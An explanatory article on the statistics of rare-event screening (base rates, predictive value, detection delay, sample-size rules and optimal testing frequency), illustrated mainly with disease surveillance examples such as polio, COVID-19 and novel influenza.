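# Screening for rare events: how testing few cases trades cost against detection delay

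## What is a rare-event screen, and why does a low base rate make it hard?

A rare-event screen is a procedure for finding a few positive cases in a large stream of mostly negative ones. Examples include newborn blood tests for inherited disorders, X-ray inspection of luggage, spot checks on a bottling line and the monitoring of vaccines for rare side effects. Developers of AI models face a similar task when they look for rare dangerous behaviour across a very large number of conversations. Few operators have the resources to examine every case thoroughly, so they either examine a small share or run a cheap, crude test on every case. Either way, they accept that they will miss some positives and detect the event later than they might have.

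Epidemiologists, industrial statisticians and signal-processing engineers have each worked on this problem, largely with their own vocabularies, so the terms need fixing first.

### The parts of a screen

A screen starts from a stream of cases, such as patients, parcels, water samples or written reports. A *screening rule* selects which cases to test, and it can be a random draw, a fixed schedule or a preference for cases that look risky. The test result is often a number, and every case above a set threshold gets a flag. One flag, or several together, triggers an alarm, which leads to a response such as a quarantine or a product recall. Screening is wasted effort without a usable response, and in StatsChat's *Why screening is hard* (2022), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley lists the lack of one first among the barriers to testing people who feel well.

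A test's *sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives that it flags. (Medical writers usually give the specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises both rates. Many screens have a second stage, in which a more expensive test re-examines the cases the first one flagged. The *escalation rate* is the share of all cases that go on to this second test.

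A test's sensitivity in the laboratory is a poor guide to how many positives the whole system finds. In its 2001 guidelines on evaluating disease surveillance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pointed out that the patient has to come to medical attention, someone has to identify the disease, and someone has to report it. The *capture probability*, *p*, is the chance that one positive case gets through every such step, and it is the product of the chances at each. Suppose a rule selects 5% of cases, the test flags 90% of the positives among them, and staff correctly recognise 80% of those. Then *p* is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 3.6%. Raising the test's sensitivity to 99% would increase *p* only to about 4%, while testing twice as many cases would double it.

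The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the event or change to when the system recognises it. Much of it may be unrelated to the test. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004), written for the CDC, divides the path from exposure to intervention into milestones, each of which takes time to reach: symptoms begin, the patient buys medicine or visits a clinic, a database records the visit, the data travel to the health department, an algorithm generates an alert, and staff decide to investigate. The CDC guidelines cite a study of *Shigella*, a bacterial gut infection, in which health officials typically heard of a case 11 days after symptoms began, long enough for the patient's contacts to infect others.

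Part of the delay is the *detection lag*, the fixed time before a new case can show up on a given test, and extra testing cannot shorten it. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, took this lag to be 14 days for an inspector looking for visible signs of the plant disease *Phytophthora ramorum* on rhododendrons, and 3 days for a portable field test.

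### The base-rate arithmetic

The *base rate*, π, is the share of all cases that are truly positive. For example, if 100 of one million cases are positive, π is 0.01%. A screen might test all one million with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

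The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. Roughly 111 flags in every 112 are wrong, although the test makes few mistakes on any one case. The negatives outnumber the positives so heavily that 1% of them swamps 90% of the positives. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

People often confuse the probability that a positive result is correct with the test's sensitivity. In one well-known survey, physicians estimated the chance that a patient had cancer after a positive test, given a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. About 95 in 100 put it near 75%, when the right answer is about 7.5%.

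The same calculation is easier to do, and to think with, in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The *likelihood ratio* of a positive result says how many times more probable that result is for a positive case than for a negative one, here 0.90/0.01 = 90. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is again a probability of 0.9%.

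The odds form separates the effect of the test from the effect of the base rate. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, give the example of a liver scan with a likelihood ratio of only 2.41. Three quarters of the patients in their data had a liver abnormality, so the prior odds were 3, the posterior odds 7.22 and the predictive value 88%. In a clinic where a quarter of patients had one, the same scan would have a predictive value of 45%. A doctor can nearly rely on a positive result from this mediocre test when the condition is common. The test in the million-case example above has a likelihood ratio almost forty times as large, but its positive results are nearly always wrong because the event is rare.

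The formula also shows that for rare events, nearly all the improvement in predictive value has to come from lowering the false-positive rate. Perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value in the worked example only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 9,999, which at 90% sensitivity means cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

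The operator also can't learn much from the raw number of flags. With no positives at all, the million tests would produce 10,000 flags on average instead of 10,089. If the errors are independent, that total typically varies by about 100 by chance, which is more than the difference of 89.

Lumley cites a *New York Times* investigation of prenatal tests for very rare genetic disorders, where a positive result had at least an 80% chance of being wrong. He also compares New Zealand with the Australian state of Victoria in January 2022. Few people in New Zealand then had Covid, so a positive rapid test in someone without symptoms or known exposure was very likely false. Infection was common in Victoria, where health authorities recommended laboratory follow-up for positives in that group but accepted other positives without it. Lumley adds that assuming nobody has one of the prenatal disorders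 is almost as likely to be correct as a negative result. In the worked example, that assumption is right for 99.99% of cases and the test for 99.0%, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether a rare-event screen is useful.

A predictive value of 0.9% is still useful. Positives are about 90 times more common in the flagged group than in the original stream, and the group contains only 1% of the cases, so a more expensive second test becomes affordable. Whether a second test is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. For even rarer events, this enrichment may not be enough. Buehler and colleagues expected the predictive value of surveillance for bioterrorism to stay near zero as long as attacks remained extremely unlikely.

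The discussion so far treats sensitivity as a fixed property of the test, but when a person does the screening, a low base rate can also reduce sensitivity. In a laboratory task modelled on baggage inspection, people made errors 7% of the time when half of the images held a target and 30% of the time when fewer than 1% did.

### Finding every case, or learning that cases exist

A screen can aim to find every positive case, because each one matters individually, or to learn that positive cases exist. These aims call for very different designs. The CDC guidelines distinguish them as two levels of sensitivity, the proportion of cases that a system detects and its ability to detect outbreaks.

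Newborn screening has the first aim, because each missed child goes untreated. So did a 1983 Kentucky programme, described in the guidelines, in which health workers actively sought reports of hepatitis A. They spent about $4,300 on staff time and telephone calls and found nine cases that the usual passive reporting would have missed. By treating those patients' contacts, they prevented an estimated seven more.

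The second aim needs only one confirmed case, so a screen can miss most positives and still achieve it. Polio surveillance is an example. According to the *Factsheet about poliomyelitis* from ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, about 70% of infected people have no symptoms, and type 1 of the virus causes irreversible paralysis in about one infection in 200. Health authorities still find polio transmission mainly by looking for children with sudden limp paralysis and testing their stool for the virus, as Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues (2026) describe in *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication*. The capture probability of such a screen cannot exceed 0.5%. But if infections are independent and doctors catch every paralysed child, the chance that the first *k* infections all escape is (199/200)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls to a half at about 138 infections and to 5% at about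 600. The screen will therefore almost surely reveal the virus even though it misses more than 99% of infections, which is good enough if several hundred undetected infections are acceptable.

Polio cases have to be confirmed because other diseases cause the same paralysis. Pakistan recorded 22,235 cases of this paralysis in 2024 and 74 cases of wild polio, about one in 300, and laboratory tests were needed to tell them apart. The eradication programme also uses the non-polio cases to check its surveillance. It counts a country's surveillance as sensitive enough only if doctors there find at least two non-polio paralysis cases a year per 100,000 children under 15 and collect adequate stool samples from 80% of paralysis patients. A district that reports no paralysis of any kind has probably stopped looking for it. Buehler and colleagues similarly say that a system meant to reassure people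 must have shown that it can detect outbreaks of the size it claims to rule out.

In June 2022, doctors identified paralytic polio in an unvaccinated adult in Rockland County, New York. Laboratories then tested wastewater and found genetically linked virus in Rockland and several surrounding counties, according to *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023*. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* estimates that the outbreak infected about 1,400 unvaccinated people, plus another 5,400 vaccinated people if the virus was equally common in both groups. Even without the vaccinated group, that is more than a thousand infections for one recognised patient.

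Success at the second aim does not help the patient in Rockland County, whose paralysis was the signal, and it also comes late. *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication* gives a target of 35 days from the onset of paralysis to notification, which programmes barely met, mainly because specimens were slow to reach the laboratories.

### How rare events arrive

One confirmed case is conclusive only where the normal number of cases is zero. Both that number and the consequences of a delay in detection depend on how the event occurs.

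Some events grow, as when head lice spread from child to child in a school and the number of new cases rises with the number of existing ones. Early on, such a process grows exponentially at a *growth rate*, *r*, and its *doubling time* is ln 2 divided by *r*. Mastin and colleagues used a rate of 0.0033 a day for *P. ramorum* on British rhododendrons, so cases doubled about every 210 days. For events that grow, the *size at detection*, the number of positive cases that have occurred by the time the event is recognised, is a better indicator of the harm than the delay is. Over a 20-day delay, the number of cases doubles if the doubling time is 20 days but increases sixteenfold if it is five. *Relevance of Indirect Transmission for Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, a simulation study, accordingly records time to detection and size at detection as separate outcomes.

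Other events are isolated and occur at a steady low rate, like kitchen fires in a town. One does not cause the next, so there is no outbreak to catch early, and the harm from a missed event is limited to that event. A screen with capture probability *p* misses a share 1 − *p* of these events for as long as it runs.

The third pattern is a lasting step change in a rate. Suppose a seal on a bottling line wears out, and from then on one bottle in 500 leaks instead of one in 5,000. A single leaking bottle doesn't show that the rate has changed, because a few bottles always leaked. The operator has to compare the number of leaks with the number expected at the old rate. This makes the second aim much harder, because the evidence is statistical and builds up only as more bottles come down the line.

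### What the designer trades

Every such design trades off the cost of tests, the detection delay and the number of false alarms. Testing less saves money but lengthens the delay. A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, and Buehler and colleagues note that each one can take up staff time in an investigation. They also ask evaluators to check whether a health department failed to respond to a true event out of complacency or because of the burden of responding.

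A monitor that runs indefinitely with a fixed chance of error each day will eventually sound a false alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is not a very useful measure. Statisticians instead use the *false-alarm interval*, or average run length, which is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. A daily check with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm has a false-alarm interval of 100 days.

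In *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2025) combine all three quantities in one problem for a lasting change at an unknown time. They minimise the worst-case average delay, subject to a minimum false-alarm interval and a maximum fraction of time that each costly test can run before the change. Their example is a battery-powered intruder detector with a low-power motion sensor and a better camera that uses more power. The limit on testing applies only before the change because most of the testing cost arises during that long uneventful period. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) explains that the delay measure already penalises every further observation after the change.

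The trade-off between these quantities depends on how observations are chosen. The naive way to save on tests is to skip observations at random. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) examines a rule that instead uses the evidence so far to decide whether to take the next observation. For a given limit on observation cost, the rule's delay and false-alarm probability approach those of the classical procedure, which takes every observation, as the permitted probability of a false alarm approaches zero. This is a limiting result that assumes a well-specified statistical model, which a health department rarely has.

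## How much later is a rare event found when only a small share of cases is tested?

In the simplest model, a screen captures each positive case independently with the same probability, *p*, and a single captured case reveals the event. The chance that the screen misses all of the first *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Summing this over *n* = 0, 1, 2, … gives the average number of cases up to and including the first captured one, which is 1/*p*. A screen that captures 1% of cases therefore takes 100 cases on average to find one. In polio surveillance, where *p* cannot exceed 0.5%, the average is at least 200.

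The number of cases that occur before detection varies widely from one event to the next. It follows a *geometric distribution*, in which short runs are the most common and a few are very long. At *p* = 1%, half of all events are detected by the 69th case. About one in twenty is detected by the fifth case, and another one in twenty is still undetected after almost 300. An operator who catches an outbreak at its fifth case has mostly been lucky, so one early success is poor evidence that the screen is good.

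Some screens need several captured cases before anyone reacts, for instance because one alone could be a laboratory error. The number of cases up to the *d*-th capture follows a *negative binomial distribution* with mean *d*/*p*. Requiring ten captures instead of one makes the average size at detection ten times as large, or 1,000 cases at *p* = 1%. It also makes the size more predictable, as the standard deviation falls from about 100% of the mean to about 31%.

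### From cases to days

How long it takes for 100 cases to occur depends on how they arise. If the cumulative number starts at one and doubles every *T* days, it reaches *n* after *T* × log<sub>2</sub> *n* days, where log<sub>2</sub> *n* is the number of doublings between 1 and *n*. Compared with a screen that catches the very first case, a screen with capture probability *p* is late by about

extra delay ≈ *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

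Suppose cases double every five days and the test is perfect. Testing 1% of cases instead of all of them then delays detection by 6.6 doublings, or 33 days. The table compares this delay with the delay for isolated events that occur once a month on average.

| Capture probability | Average size at detection | Extra delay if cases double every 5 days | Average wait if isolated events occur once a month |
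|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | none | 1 month |
| 10% | 10 | 17 days | 10 months |
| 1% | 100 | 33 days | 100 months |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 days | 1,000 months |

Each row has a tenth of the capture probability of the row above. For the growing event, each step multiplies the size at detection by ten but adds only about 17 days, because new cases arrive faster and faster. The delay is therefore logarithmic in 1/*p*, while the harm, if it is proportional to the number of cases, is linear in 1/*p*. Cutting tests from 1% to 0.1% delays detection by about 17 days, and nine tenths of all cases before detection occur in that time.

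With isolated events, cutting the share of cases tested also lengthens the delay by the same factor. If one event occurs each month, a screen that captures 1% of them will, on average, miss 99 and take 100 months, or more than eight years, to find the first. Light sampling is therefore much better suited to events that grow than to events that only recur, at least if the aim is to find them within a reasonable time.

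The 33 days is the time the outbreak takes to reach its average size at detection. The average delay is somewhat shorter, about 29 days, because an outbreak found at its 300th case has grown for less than two doubling times longer than one found at its 100th. This difference is nearly the same for any small *p*, so halving a small capture probability still adds about one doubling time to the average delay. The rule holds only if the outbreak can keep growing until it is detected. In a school of 300 children, a check that captures 0.1% of head-lice cases has a 74% chance of missing every case even if all 300 children catch lice.

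### Adding a fixed delay

The outbreak also continues to grow during the detection lag. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, included this lag in a simulation. Each infected person infects a random number of others, and each new infection has some chance of entering the detection system. The simulation stops once enough infected people have entered the system and a fixed delay has passed. The average number of cases at detection, E[*C*], is approximately

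E[*C*] ≈ *d* × *R*<sub>0</sub><sup>*g*</sup> / *p*

Here *d* is the number of captured cases needed to trigger detection and *p* is the capture probability, so *d*/*p* is the negative binomial mean. *R*<sub>0</sub>, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people whom one person infects when nobody is immune. The delay *g* is the time from the infection of the *d*-th captured person to detection, measured in generations. A generation is the typical time between one infection and the next in the chain. Cases multiply by *R*<sub>0</sub> in each generation, so they multiply by *R*<sub>0</sub><sup>*g*</sup> during the delay. With an *R*<sub>0</sub> of 2.5 and a delay of two generations, the outbreak is 6.25 times as large at detection as it was when the *d*-th captured person was infected.

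British laboratories first found the Alpha variant of the coronavirus in a sample from September 2020. In *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) assumed that about 25% of infections in the UK became reported cases and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of those, which makes *p* about 1%. They also assumed that each person infected 1.5 others, about 5.5 days later, and that seven days passed between infection and sampling. With these numbers the formula gives 95 × 1.5<sup>7/5.5</sup>, or about 160 infections at detection. Their more detailed simulations gave an average of 159. Because both calculations use the same inputs, this agreement supports the algebra but doesn't show whether the inputs were right. The simulated sizes had the wide spread of a geometric distribution, with a standard deviation of 158 and a 95th percentile of 476.

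Czuppon and colleagues estimated that the first Alpha infection occurred about 46 days before the sample, give or take 19.5 days. Smooth growth from a single infection at the same rate would have taken about 67 days, partly because outbreaks that survive their first few infections tend to be those that happened to start fast. The logarithmic rule is therefore more reliable for comparing two screens than for dating the start of an outbreak.

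### Would more surveillance have found COVID-19 sooner?

Liu and colleagues applied their simulation to Wuhan. Hospital monitoring, in which emergency departments test patients with severe infectious symptoms for whole families of viruses, would have found COVID-19 after 2,292 infections on average, compared with an estimated 3,413 at the actual discovery. Wastewater monitoring would have needed 4,575, because the virus from a few people is hard to detect in the sewage of the 650,000 people served by one treatment plant. In the simulation, wastewater monitoring was earlier than the actual discovery only where a plant served fewer than 480,000 people. The median plant worldwide serves about 30,000, so the Wuhan result is a poor guide to smaller towns.

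Hospital monitoring would have found the outbreak with a third fewer infections, but only three days earlier. The actual number of infections at detection was about 1.5 times the number under hospital monitoring, a difference of 0.6 of a doubling. An improvement in capture probability brings detection forward by a certain number of doublings, so it saves far more time when the disease spreads slowly. In the same model, hospital monitoring would have found HIV/AIDS 110 weeks earlier.

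The figure of 3,413 is also an estimate, from other researchers' simulations of the early epidemic. Liu and colleagues kept only the quarter of those simulations with the most cases and hospital admissions, because at least six people in Wuhan had been in hospital with the disease by 29 December 2019.

The researchers also tested the model by predicting when each of the 50 US states would find its first COVID-19 case in early 2020. The predictions were wrong by 0.97 weeks on average. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but if cases double every five days, they grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. The predictions also depended on the probability that an infected traveller would be found, which nobody had measured. The researchers reasoned that it lay between 3% and 55% and chose 10%. At the same doubling time, the logarithmic rule implies that choosing 3% would have made the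 predicted dates about 9 days later, and choosing 55% would have made them about 12 days earlier. The small error is therefore only moderate evidence for the model.

### Speed, volume and slow epidemics

Cutting the fixed delay by a week reduces the size at detection by a factor of 2<sup>7/*T*</sup>, where *T* is the doubling time in days, and the formula gives the same reduction for testing 2<sup>7/*T*</sup> times as many cases. Brett and Rohani (2022), in *Containing novel SARS-CoV-2 variants at source is possible with high-intensity sequencing*, found the same trade-off in a model of whether a new variant is identified before it is first exported to another country. For a variant that doubled every three days, cutting the delay by a week helped as much as sequencing five times the share of infections, which matches the formula's value of 2<sup>7/3</sup>, or 5.04. For an epidemic that doubles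 every four weeks, cutting the delay by a week helps only as much as running 19% more tests. In December 2021, US sequences took a median of about 21 days to reach the main public database, long enough for a variant that doubles every three days to multiply 128-fold.

For some detection systems, slow epidemics rather than fast ones determine how sensitive the system has to be. Many detectors respond to the current rate of new cases, as when clinics notice an unusual number of patients in one week. In exponential growth, that rate equals the growth rate, *r*, times the cumulative number of cases. Suppose the aim is to notice an epidemic before it has infected 1% of the population. When it reaches 1%, an epidemic that doubles weekly is infecting 0.69% of the population a week, but one that doubles every four weeks is infecting only 0.17% a week. The slow epidemic produces the weaker signal,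 so a detector sensitive enough for it will also notice the fast one.

A reporting delay of *D* days weakens both signals, because the data come from an earlier point, when the epidemic was smaller. The visible rate becomes *r*e<sup>−*rD*</sup> times the cumulative number of cases, and the delay reduces it more for the fast epidemic. With a ten-day delay, an epidemic that doubles every three days has a visible rate of 0.16% a week by the time it has infected 1% of the population. One that doubles every four weeks has a rate of 0.14%, so it still sets the requirement. The faster epidemic has the lower rate only when the delay exceeds about 11 days.

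This argument doesn't apply to systems that have to accumulate multiple captured cases, where the outbreak grows by the full factor *R*<sub>0</sub><sup>*g*</sup> during the delay. Responding also takes time, and a fast epidemic makes the response more urgent. If officials need a week to act, only about four of the 11 days are left for reporting.

A variant that spreads faster can also be detected earlier and still do more harm. Oliveira Roster, Kissler and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance strategies for the detection of new pathogen variants across epidemiological contexts*, simulated a new coronavirus variant in New York City. According to a summary by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *More testing, sequencing key to quickly detecting new infectious disease variants* (2024), a small increase in transmissibility brought detection forward by 60 days but added 133 infections per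 100,000 people. Raising the share of samples sequenced by one percentage point brought detection forward by 44 days and prevented 502 infections per 100,000. The 44-day figure is not a reliable guide for other places, because the benefit of one more percentage point depends on the share already sequenced. By the logarithmic rule, going from 1% to 2% saves one doubling time, while going from 20% to 21% saves 7% of one.

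### A new influenza virus, step by step

*Detection of Novel Influenza Viruses Through Community and Healthcare Testing* (Morris, Gilmer and colleagues, 2024) estimates every step that goes into the capture probability for a new influenza virus spreading between people at a low level in the United States. The table shows the paper's assumptions for urgent care centres and emergency departments, for a virus about as severe as seasonal influenza. The last column multiplies the middle values.

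| Step | Assumed range | Middle value | Share of infections remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infected person develops symptoms | 40–80% | 60% | 60% |
| The person goes to urgent or emergency care | 10–20% | 15% | 9% |
| Staff there test for influenza | 10–90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| The test takes place while the virus is detectable | 50–85% | 67.5% | 3.0% |
| The test detects the virus | 80–100% | 90% | 2.7% |
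| Staff forward the positive specimen to a public health laboratory | 50% | 50% | 1.4% |

The last step, forwarding the specimen, matters because most commercial tests cannot distinguish a new influenza A virus from a seasonal one. Without that step, the patient is counted as another case of flu.

If 100 people in the country catch the virus in a month, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.014)<sup>100</sup>, or about 75%. Morris and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of values from the ranges and obtained a median of 72%, with 95% of the results between 44% and 92%. In this scenario, no setting found more than 3% of the infections. With 1,000 infections in a month, urgent and emergency care would be almost certain to find at least one.

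Forwarding every positive specimen would double the capture probability and raise the monthly chance of detection from 72% to 92%. A perfect test would add less than four percentage points. Randomly testing 3–6% of the population each month would give a 77% chance of detection, slightly better than urgent care, but would take more than ten million tests a month. Testing at urgent care finds over 15 times as many cases per test.

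The best place to look also depends on how severe the virus is. If it were as severe as seasonal influenza, hospitals and intensive care units would each have less than a 15% chance of finding one of the 100 infections, because so few infected people become ill enough to go there. If it were as severe as recent human infections with H5N1 bird flu, intensive care units alone would almost certainly find one.

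Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration used these estimates when H5N1 appeared in the milk of dairy cattle in 2024. Chen, Dean and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid risk assessment to address emerging concerns of HPAI in raw and pasteurized milk*, put the capture probability in urgent care at 1.29% and calculated that 233 people would have to be infected for a 95% chance of at least one confirmed case. The geometric formula gives almost the same answer, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0129), or 231. The answers differ because the CDC model fixes only the average number of infections and lets the actual number vary, so the requirement becomes −ln(0.05)/0.0129, which rounds up to 233. Uncertainty about the capture probability has a much larger effect, giving a range of 115 to 516 infections. If infections were as severe as recent H5N1 infections, hospitals would capture 8.79% of cases and 34 infections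 would be enough.

### What does finding nothing show?

The same formula gives an upper limit on the base rate after a run of negative results. Suppose a laboratory tests *n* randomly chosen cases with a perfect test and finds no positives. If the base rate were π, the chance of this would be (1 − π)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives an upper limit of about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 negative tests, the laboratory can rule out a base rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

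The 95% confidence level means that a base rate above 1% would produce 300 negatives in a row less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the base rate is below 1%, which also depends on how likely higher rates seemed before the tests.

A designer can turn the calculation round and choose the number of tests in advance. The *design prevalence* is the lowest base rate that the survey has to be able to detect. At 95% confidence, the sample size is

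*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − design prevalence)

Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023) use this formula in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* to show that it takes 149 sequences to find a virus variant that causes 2% of infections.

The weekly targets in CDC's *Influenza Virologic Surveillance Right Size Roadmap* (2022) match the same formula. At the peak of the flu season, US laboratories should have a 95% chance each week of finding a new virus that makes up one in 700 influenza-positive specimens. The formula gives about 2,100 specimens, and the official target is 2,095. The design prevalence is one in 200 early and late in the season, which takes 598 specimens, and one in four in summer, which takes 11.

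These shares are of specimens that have already tested positive for influenza, so they depend on how much ordinary flu is circulating. CDC chose one in 200 because that is roughly the level at which laboratories first found the pandemic H1N1 virus in April 2009, when seasonal flu was declining. At the peak, seasonal viruses are much more common and the new one makes up a smaller share of positive specimens, so one in 700 gives a similar ability to detect it. Laboratory capacity also influenced the targets. States need to meet the peak target for only four weeks a season, the median number they had achieved in seasons with little flu.

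If the event is growing, each day's results add to the chance of having found it. Wohl and colleagues consider a variant that starts as one in 10,000 infections and grows by about 10% a day, doubling roughly every seven days. For a 95% chance of finding it within 30 days, laboratories would need 1,106 sequences a week. For the same chance of finding it by day 47, just before it reaches 1% of infections, they would need 196 a week. Testing less than a fifth as much delays detection by 17 days, as the logarithmic rule predicts.

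Chen and colleagues applied the reasoning to raw milk, of which Americans consume about 1.8 million servings a day. If surveillance finds no case in 30 days, there were probably fewer than 233 infections, or 4.25 per million servings. After 90 days without a case, the limit falls to 1.42 per million. A separate model, based on the amount of virus in milk and an assumed relation between dose and illness, had predicted 2.06 cases per million servings, or about 335 in 90 days.

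By 18 September 2024, about six months after the first reports of infected cattle, US surveillance had found no human case from food. This is hard to reconcile with the central prediction, because at a capture probability of 1.29%, surveillance would miss all 335 cases only about 1.3% of the time. The risk may have been lower, as the model's range goes down to 0.37 per million. Surveillance may also have captured fewer than 1.29% of cases. The CDC model relies on respiratory illness to prompt a test, but of the 46 human H5N1 cases reported in the United States by the end of October 2024, only 36% had respiratory symptoms, while 93% had inflamed eyes.

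### When silence is weaker evidence than it looks

The rule of three assumes that the test finds every positive case in the sample. If its sensitivity is *s*, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*s* × *n*). With 2,095 specimens and a sensitivity of 90%, a week without a finding rules out a new virus only at a prevalence above about one in 630, rather than one in 700. Testing about 230 more specimens would make up for this. An unknown sensitivity is a more serious problem. If the test cannot recognise the new virus at all, every result will be negative, and testing more specimens will only create false confidence.

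A sample that yields no usable sequence does less harm than a false negative, because the laboratory knows which samples failed and can replace them but can't tell a false negative from a true negative. Wohl and colleagues assume that one sample in five fails this way, so a laboratory that needs 109 sequences should start with 137 samples.

The formula also assumes a random sample, and samples from clinics are rarely random. This bias can make a variant easier to find. Wohl and colleagues describe a variant that produces more virus in each patient, so tests detect it more often and more of its samples are good enough to sequence. It causes 2% of infections but makes up 2.7% of the available samples, so finding it takes 109 sequences instead of 149. A variant that causes milder illness can be harder to find. If its infections were half as likely as others to reach the laboratory, finding it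 at the same 2% of infections would take about 295 sequences.

Even a sample that represents a whole country can include too few cases from the place where a rare event occurs. CDC divides its national target among the states by population, and Wyoming's share at the peak is four specimens a week. If a new virus were spreading only in Wyoming, testing four specimens would give a 95% chance of finding it in a given week only once it caused more than half of the state's influenza.

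Because of the detection lag, it also takes time before an absence of new cases becomes informative. In November 2023, doctors in the UK found one person infected with a swine influenza virus, A(H1N2)v, who had no known contact with pigs and so had probably caught it from someone else. No further cases were found. In *Epidemiological inference at the threshold of data availability*, Fozard, Thomson and Illingworth (2024) estimated how soon health officials could have concluded that the outbreak was over. They put the capture probability at 4–10%, since between a quarter and a half of people with flu-like illness see a doctor and doctors swabbed about 18% of those who did. They then simulated millions of outbreaks with different reproduction numbers and kept those in which surveillance found exactly one case.

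Unlike the rule of three, this method gives a probability that the outbreak has ended, but it requires assumptions about which reproduction numbers were plausible beforehand. The probability reached 95% after 19 days without a second case if *p* was 10%, and after 29 days if *p* was 4%. Much of that wait is due to the lag between symptoms and detection, which was 18 days for the first patient and was assumed to be the same for everyone in the simulations. Two weeks without a second case therefore gave information only about people who had fallen ill at least four days before the first detection. At that point the outbreak had a 66–88% chance of being over, but if it was still going, the median number of active infections was between 57 and 91.

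## How often should one test, and is a faster test worth its price?

Many screens run at intervals. A city might test its sewage for a virus every few days, and a developer might evaluate an AI model every few months. Each test costs money, but a longer interval gives an outbreak more time to grow before the next test. Olejarz, Oliveira Roster and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance*, calculate the interval that minimizes the combined cost of testing and illness.

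In their model, new outbreaks start at random, at an average rate of *λ* a day, and each then grows exponentially at the growth rate *r*. A laboratory tests one sample every Δ days, at a cost of *c*<sub>1</sub> each time. A single test has a chance *q* of picking up any given case, so it detects an outbreak of *n* cases with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Officials stop the outbreak as soon as a test detects it, and each case up to that point costs *c*<sub>2</sub>. The average cost per day is therefore

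*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub>/Δ + *λ* × *c*<sub>2</sub> × E[*n*]

where E[*n*] is the average size at detection.

### The square-root rule

An outbreak of *n* cases produces about *rn* new cases a day. If *q* is small, each test detects the outbreak with a probability of about *qn*, and the laboratory runs 1/Δ tests a day, so the chance of detection is about *qn*/Δ a day. Dividing this by *rn* gives the chance of detection per new case, which is *q*/(*r*Δ). The number of cases cancels out, so this chance stays the same as the outbreak grows and works like a capture probability. The average number of new cases before detection is its inverse, *r*Δ/*q*. Adding the first case, which testing cannot prevent, gives

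E[*n*] ≈ 1 + *r*Δ/*q*

Olejarz and colleagues reach the same expression by simplifying a longer formula. It holds when *q* is small and the outbreak grows only a little between one test and the next. With this expression, the cost per day is *c*<sub>1</sub>/Δ + *λc*<sub>2</sub>(1 + *r*Δ/*q*). Setting its derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives *c*<sub>1</sub>/Δ² = *λc*<sub>2</sub>*r*/*q*, so the best testing frequency is

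1/Δ = √(*λ* × *c*<sub>2</sub> × *r* / (*c*<sub>1</sub> × *q*))

Suppose an outbreak starts once every 1,000 days on average, so that *λ* is 0.001. Cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, doubling about every week, and each case costs $10,000. A test costs $500 and has a 1% chance of detecting any given case. The best frequency is then √(1/5), or about 0.45 tests a day, or one every 2.2 days. The average size at detection is about 23 cases. The table uses the longer formula to compare this interval with some others.

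| Interval between tests | Cost of tests per day | Average size at detection | Cost of cases per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $500 | 11 | $110 | $610 |
| 2.2 days | $224 | 23 | $235 | $458 |
| 7 days | $71 | 74 | $740 | $811 |
| 14 days | $36 | 166 | $1,658 | $1,693 |

At the best interval, testing and avoidable harm cost almost the same. Over 1,000 days the laboratory runs 447 tests, which cost about $224,000, and the one outbreak expected in that time causes about 22 avoidable cases, which also cost about $224,000. The two match because the cost of tests is proportional to the testing frequency and the cost of avoidable harm is inversely proportional to it, and the sum of two such quantities is smallest where they are equal. An operator can use this as a rough check. If a programme has spent far more on tests over many years than the outbreaks it was looking for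 have cost, it probably tests too often.

Nobody knows *λ* or *c*<sub>2</sub> accurately for a pathogen that has not yet appeared. But every input is under the square root, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four only doubles or halves the testing frequency. In the example, either mistake raises the total cost by about 25%.

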